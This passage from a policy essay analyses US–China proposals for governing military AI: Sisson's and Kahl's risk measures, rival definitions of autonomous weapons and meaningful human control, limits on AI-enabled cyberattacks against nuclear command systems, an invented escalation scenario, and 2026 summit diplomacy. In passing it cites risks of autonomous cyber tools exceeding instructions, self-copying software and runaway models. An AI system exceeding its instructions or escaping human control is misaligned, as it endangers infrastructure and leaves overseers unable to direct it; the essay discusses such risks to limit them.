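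Kahl doesn't conclude that cooperation is hopeless. He looks for "no-regrets" measures, ones that are worth taking even if a verifiable agreement never follows, and lists eight possibilities:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents, sorted by Sisson's three criteria
- agreed definitions of her four kinds of government use
- an exchange of principles and documents, but not code, on how each side tests military AI
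- notice of peacetime exercises that involve AI, such as drone swarms, with a report on safety lessons afterwards
- standard procedures for communicating when an AI system has unintended effects
- protection of official channels against fakes, including a promise not to imitate the other side's messages with AI and agreed ways to verify texts and voices
- a pledge that in peacetime encounters, such as when aircraft intercept each other or ships shadow each other, a person must approve any use of weapons
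- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3, as a supplement to the 2024 Biden–Xi statement

Most of these avoid the problem Kahl raises, because a government can announce an exercise or agree on a definition without revealing how its weapons work. In choosing them, he also considers whether the two governments can do anything about a danger, a criterion missing from Sisson's three methods. It may be better to start with a moderate danger that is easy to remedy than with a severe one that has no workable remedy.

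The two pledges of restraint at the end of the list are harder to check. The one on NC3 would fill a gap, since the 2024 statement doesn't cover attacks on nuclear command systems, but it would ban only interference that uses AI. A state that found an intruder in its warning network might never learn whether the attackers had used AI, and by now few would work without it. The pledge would be clearer if it ruled out all interference with NC3, though governments that want to keep that option in wartime would find it harder to accept. Sisson's later proposal is weaker. According to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), she would require that humans initiate any AI-enabled cyberattack on NC3 but would not ban such attacks.

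The pledge on peacetime encounters depends on what counts as human approval. Sun warns that many systems nominally have a human in or on the loop, but that person only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene. A government should therefore be able to show that its human control is genuine. He would also vary the requirement by task. Nuclear command and the identification of targets for lethal attacks would need a human in or on the loop, while some surveillance and logistics could eventually run with the human out of the loop.

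American policy is stricter on nuclear weapons, because it requires a human *in* the loop. Sun doesn't speak for Beijing, but his wording shows how two governments could both endorse "human control" and mean different things by it. Sun's exception for surveillance is also hard to reconcile with Sisson's model, in which a system that only watches, like the unarmed satellites in the Petrov incident, can still start a crisis.

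Official language has not settled the matter. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Donald Trump and Xi had agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Such an agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but "involve" is looser than Kahl's requirement that a person approve each use of weapons.

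### Does trust have to come first?

Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, thinks the main obstacle is political. She describes the rivalry over AI as a security dilemma, a term the political scientist John Herz introduced in 1950. When one state arms to protect itself, others feel less safe because they can't be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less secure. Washington talks of "winning the AI race" and restricts technology exports in the name of national security, and Beijing sees this as an attempt to hold China back. Xiao concludes that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way forward.

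Sisson also treats the missing probabilities as a sign of the security dilemma. That seems mistaken, because two close allies couldn't calculate them either. But mistrust would affect how each side used a ranking. If American negotiators ranked Chinese drone swarms first, Chinese negotiators would wonder whether the Americans had picked the most dangerous system or the one in which China was ahead.

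Xiao suggests that the two countries stop treating their competition as existential, keep official channels open during crises and work together on AI safety. Xiao also suggests drawing "red lines" around areas too sensitive for cooperation, which would stay off the agenda. Sun uses the same phrase in a nearly opposite sense, for military uses of AI that the two countries should discuss and agree to rule out. The dialogue's work on glossaries seems useful, given that two scholars at one institute use the term so differently.

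Qi Haotian, another contributor to the 2026 collection, argues the situation is worse than a security dilemma. In a pure security dilemma, each state wants only to be safe, so reassurance can help. Qi thinks both countries also want to use AI to change the military balance in their favor. If so, better understanding won't end the competition, because each side may already understand the other well.

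Events since 2024 suggest that some steps don't have to wait for trust. Biden and Xi made their statement when there was little trust. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the arrangement has no means of verification or enforcement and classes it as confidence-building rather than arms control. Such measures are voluntary, and rivals use them because they don't trust each other. The new channel resembles Kahl's proposal for communicating about unintended effects, though he also wanted agreed procedures.

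Still, Xiao has a point, because a channel doesn't help if nobody answers. AsiaOne reports that Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts the value of the existing military hotline because Chinese officials refused American calls when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She says Chinese officials won't talk until their top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days. An AI-powered crisis might be over or out of control by then.

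### What the model can decide

Sisson accepts that her model leaves out the technical detail and politics that her colleagues want. She found that most discussion of military AI was either too technical for policymakers to use or too abstract to yield general principles. Her model is deliberately simple, and she says its goal "is not to prove or to predict." She wants it to move people from trading stories about real and imagined incidents to discussing the concepts and values behind a decision.

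The model is a modest success by that standard. Its four phases give negotiators a common way to describe an incident without first deciding whose fault it was. Negotiators also have to give reasons for their priorities. Someone who wants to start with NC3, for example, has to say whether that is because an attack is likely, imminent or potentially terrible, and each reason invites a different reply.

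The model provides no way to choose among those reasons, and the worked example shows that the choice can matter more than any fact about the weapons. The choice depends on political judgments about how much extra risk of a small clash a government would accept to reduce the risk of a huge one, and which dangers it thinks fall mainly on its own side. Two rivals may never make these judgments the same way.

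The two governments may not need to agree on how to rank the dangers. A danger that ranks near the top under every method is a good candidate for early talks, even if they never agree on why. To find such dangers, the American and Chinese teams could each rank the same list privately and compare results, much as they exchanged memos on AI failures before their early meetings.

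## What limits are proposed for autonomous weapons and cyberattacks?

Sisson and O'Hanlon would set limits by target rather than by type of weapon. O'Hanlon would not let AI decide to attack nuclear-capable weapons, even if the attack used conventional arms. In September 2026, Sisson proposed a similar rule for cyberattacks on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) and important infrastructure. Neither rule would stop autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, from being used against tanks or patrol boats.

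Sisson has worked on military AI since at least 2020. Her Brookings CV lists a Stanley Center publication from that year, *The Militarization of Artificial Intelligence*, with Jennifer Spindle, Paul Scharre and Vadim Kozyulin. The best guide to where the United States and China might agree on autonomous weapons is the pair of glossaries that American and Chinese experts compiled for the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The two teams wrote the definitions, which do not state Sisson's or O'Hanlon's own positions, and the Americans stress that theirs are not official.

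### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The American glossary, published by Brookings (2024), takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons. Under that definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. The directive doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." How strict that requirement is depends largely on how "appropriate" is interpreted.

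China would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) reproduces the test from a working paper that China submitted to the United Nations in 2022. An "unacceptable" weapon has at least these five features:

- it carries enough force to kill
- no human intervenes at any point in its mission
- nobody can stop it once it is active
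- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what people predicted

Few militaries would want a weapon like that. The test seems to require all five features, so a manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding an off switch. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must stay under human control, let people intervene at any time and comply with the laws of war.

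Many real weapons would fall between the Chinese categories of acceptable and unacceptable. One example is a drone that circles for hours, searching for enemy radar signals, and dives into the first radar it finds. If enemy jamming cut its radio link, nobody could intervene, so it wouldn't be acceptable under the Chinese test. But it wouldn't be unacceptable either, because it attacks only radars. Under the American definition it is an autonomous weapon, and the Pentagon could use it if commanders had exercised enough judgment before the launch.

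The two teams also define "autonomy" differently. The Americans call a system autonomous if it pursues its goals independently "or with minimal supervision," while the Chinese define autonomous control as operating without human intervention. A drone with a supervisor who can veto its attacks is therefore autonomous in the American sense but arguably not in the Chinese one. A mutual promise not to use autonomous systems against each other's nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) could therefore restrict the United States more than China.

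Official policy is still changing. In a memorandum on 5 June 2026, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive so that AI respects the chain of command, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026). The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster. Earlier in the year, the US government had told agencies to phase out products from the AI company Anthropic, which would not allow its language models to be used in fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. A Chinese defense ministry spokesman responded to the American demands on AI companies by calling for human control of "all relevant weapon systems," according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). China has used the same loose phrase at the United Nations.

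A wider treaty seems unlikely soon. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country would sign the declaration at an international summit, though the Chinese delegation again endorsed human control of weapons. Yang's *‘Machine warfare is coming’* reports that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, also doubts that states will conclude a major global convention in the short term and urges practical talks instead.

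### What would "meaningful human control" require?

Diplomats and scholars often propose limiting weapons' autonomy by requiring "meaningful human control." The American experts say this has three parts: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that the attack is lawful; and the weapon's designers have built and tested it so that trained people can control it effectively.

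The Chinese experts point out that scholars use this phrase, but it is not an official military term. They understand it to mean that humans confirm what the system is doing at critical points, such as when it verifies a target and before it strikes, rather than relying on the machine's judgment alone.

The American definition is mostly about the quality of the decision, while the Chinese one is mostly about its timing. An officer who launches the anti-radar drone after studying the area could satisfy the American definition, even though the drone picks its target three hours later. The Chinese definition would require someone to confirm that target before the strike. An exhausted operator who confirms every target without looking at the evidence might satisfy the Chinese definition but would fail the American one.

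The Chinese experts have written the stricter rule on timing. Their government has not adopted it, and China's official test for acceptable weapons requires only that people be *able* to intervene. A joint definition could combine the two by requiring that a person confirm each target shortly before the attack, with enough information and time to refuse. Either military might find that too strict for defenses against incoming missiles, because an engagement can last only seconds.

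### Who may start a cyberattack?

Cyberattacks fit these definitions poorly because both teams wrote them with weapons and strikes in mind. Such attacks may also be harder to contain. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that a physical weapon still depends on logistics after humans lose control of it. Software needs no fuel or ammunition, and it can sometimes copy itself to new machines. The 2024 statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but no comparable understanding covers attacks on power grids.

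Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, address this problem in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Both have taken part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, but the paper presents an American and a Chinese perspective rather than a joint plan.

According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, Sisson would give humans sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the victim might be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

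Jiang wants red lines, which Sun describes as uses to rule out. They would bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons, which largely restates the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control. Without a shared definition, he worries, with some support from the glossaries, that the two governments could use identical words to justify different levels of autonomy.

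In a March 2026 interview that his university reprinted, Jiang said today's language models are too unpredictable and insecure for lethal autonomous weapons (Yang, 2026, *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理*).

Sisson and Jiang propose nearly the same limit on attacks against nuclear command systems. Both would forbid a machine to start such an attack but would still let a person order one. That makes the proposals easier for a military to accept, but a president who lost early-warning data to a cyberattack would not be much reassured to learn that a human had approved it.

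"Start" is also hard to apply to an operation that can last months. Attackers may break into a network in peacetime, explore it, leave hidden software behind and use it only when a war begins. If a general approves the break-in and an AI system later chooses when to shut down the power, a government could claim that a human started the attack. Sisson's rule would be stronger if it required a separate human decision before any step that disrupts or destroys something. The break-in would still be a problem, because the victim can't easily tell whether the intruder plans to spy or to sabotage.

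The word "infrastructure" will cause arguments too. Electricity, banking and hospitals are obvious examples, but military bases use the civilian power grid, and war planners in both countries will probably want to be able to attack it.

### One incident, step by step

Jiang's main worry is that automated cyber exchanges could escalate before people can intervene. One country's defensive AI responds to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the response for an attack and retaliates. An invented case shows where each proposal would help:

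1. Software guarding a military network in country A detects an intruder and traces the traffic to a server in country B.
2. The software disables the server. Nobody in A knows that the server also relays data from one of B's early-warning radars.
3. Part of B's radar picture disappears, and its officers suspect an attack on their NC3.
4. B has an automated cyber tool ready to attack A's command network in return.

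Sisson's rule might not prevent step 2, because A's officers would call the software's action defense and don't know that it affects NC3. A rule about location would work better here than a rule about targets, which can't protect a target that nobody has recognized. The software could block traffic and isolate computers inside A's own network, but a person would have to approve any action on a foreign one. However, an intruder could do more damage while the software waits for approval.

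Suppose A does require approval. An officer sees the server's address, a 97% estimate that it is hostile and a 30-second countdown, and clicks "approve." This meets the Chinese experts' request for human confirmation before a strike, but the officer hardly has the information the American definition requires. A good shared definition would rule out such an approval, but it could not supply the missing fact about the radar.

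The hotline becomes useful at step 3. Under Jiang's proposal, A could tell B that the operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. But A may not know that anything has gone wrong, because its software has recorded a successful defense. B would have to call first and admit to a possible attacker that part of its warning system is down. Even if A then explained honestly, B would know that a deliberate attacker might say the same thing.

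Sisson's rule would probably do the most good at step 4. B's officers know that they are retaliating and what their tool will hit, so they are much less likely to misunderstand what the rule covers. If a person has to order the counterattack, there is time to phone A or check the radar. The rule would prevent two machines from fighting before anyone has understood the first mistake, though a frightened person could still make the same mistake more slowly and order the counterattack.

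The rule can also discourage governments from using the hotline. If A has promised that humans will start every such attack, telling B that A's software acted without orders means admitting that A broke its promise, so A might prefer to say nothing. The governments could reduce this problem by agreeing not to count an unintended action as a violation if it is reported promptly, but each would then worry that the other was passing off deliberate attacks as unintended.

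### Can anyone check?

This rule is even harder to verify than limits on drones. B's investigators might recover the attacking software and study every line without learning whether a person or a program launched it. They also may not know who sent it, because attackers can route their traffic through other countries and imitate other groups' tools. B might therefore accuse A of breaking the rule after an attack by a criminal gang.

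Even if its rival can't check, a government has some reason of its own to follow such a rule, as MacCarthy and Schonander argued about the 2024 statement. No leader wants software to start a war by accident. This incentive works best where restraint carries little military risk. A military that believes its networks will fall within seconds unless software strikes back has a strong reason to cheat, and the other side probably couldn't prove it. The red line on nuclear command is therefore likely to hold better than the wider protection for infrastructure, where militaries will more often be tempted to act fast.

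Pressure to use AI is growing in both countries. Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, observes that Washington is speeding up its use of AI in defense to keep its advantages, while Xi has repeatedly called for faster adoption by China's armed forces. In September 2026, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one, and cited AI-directed strikes in the US-Israeli war with Iran.

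### Would anyone answer the hotline?

The United States and China already have a leaders' hotline, a Defense Telephone Link and contacts through their embassies. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that these are not enough for an AI emergency and that a dedicated channel could improve speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. If a compromised AI system attacked infrastructure in several countries, for example, American officials might need to quickly reach Chinese counterparts who understand the technology.

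Carla Freeman's doubts about the existing military hotline also apply to a new one, because neither better equipment nor an expert on duty would let Chinese officials talk before their leaders had settled on a response. In a January 2026 article cited by AsiaOne, she adds that China's rigid hierarchy discourages junior officers from taking initiative with the Americans.

Jiang's proposal partly answers Freeman's objection, because a government can send the message "still under investigation" before it has decided what happened or whom to blame. Leaders in both countries could approve a few such messages in advance and let duty officers send them within minutes. Regular practice might also help. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. None of this would force Beijing to answer if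 its leaders thought silence was useful, so the objection still holds for the most political crises, though it is weaker for a small technical accident that both sides want to resolve quickly.

### What the governments did in 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao and colleagues. Shortly before, CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) had urged Trump to seek measures to prevent military accidents without putting unrealistic limits on new technology. The dialogue that followed was about AI more broadly. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September.

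A trade forum is an odd place to discuss weapons. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI, while in Washington several agencies share the work. Critics mentioned in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect China to use talks about AI risk to complain about American export controls, and a trade forum makes that easier.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official accounts of the September summit, which nearly match. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred name for AI, and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue." In both accounts, the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and both include the channel for AI incidents. The next exchange would occur "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one.

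China's foreign ministry also said the two sides had agreed to sign a memorandum on strengthening crisis communications and preventing crises between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry reported only an agreement to sign and gave few details. Still, the memorandum may matter more to Jiang's proposal than the AI channel does, because it involves the armed forces.

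The AI channel seems to have a different purpose. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its AI models. As of 17 November, before the next talks, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A warning sent through it about a stolen or runaway model might never reach the officers who watch for missile attacks.

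The threshold for an alert will be hard to set because the experts don't agree on what loss of control means. The American team defines it as a situation in which humans can't direct or oversee an AI system. A later Chinese glossary from Tsinghua CISS also includes any system that fails to operate as its users intended. If a cyber tool damaged the wrong server and its operators shut it down a minute later, the incident would count as loss of control under the Chinese definition but probably not under the American one, so China might expect an alert that the United States saw no reason to send.

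Neither ABC News nor Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) mentions any renewal of the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons at the September summit. The leaders may still have discussed it, as Bessent's November remark about involving humans in military AI decisions suggests, but his remark is one government's account of the conversation.

There is no good evidence that Sisson and Jiang influenced any of this. Their paper came out about two weeks before the summit, but the presidents had agreed on a dialogue in May. Neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals, and others also had the idea of an incident channel.

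Americans also disagree about what the official talks should achieve. MacCarthy and Schonander criticize Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, for wanting agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, to a lesser extent, America's. They think he is treating the talks as an arms control negotiation. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, expects something closer to a crisis management mechanism in which the two governments also define red lines. Triolo's version would leave the most room for Jiang's ideas, but it would require the militaries to take part. So far, the treasury and commerce ministries have been the most visible participants.
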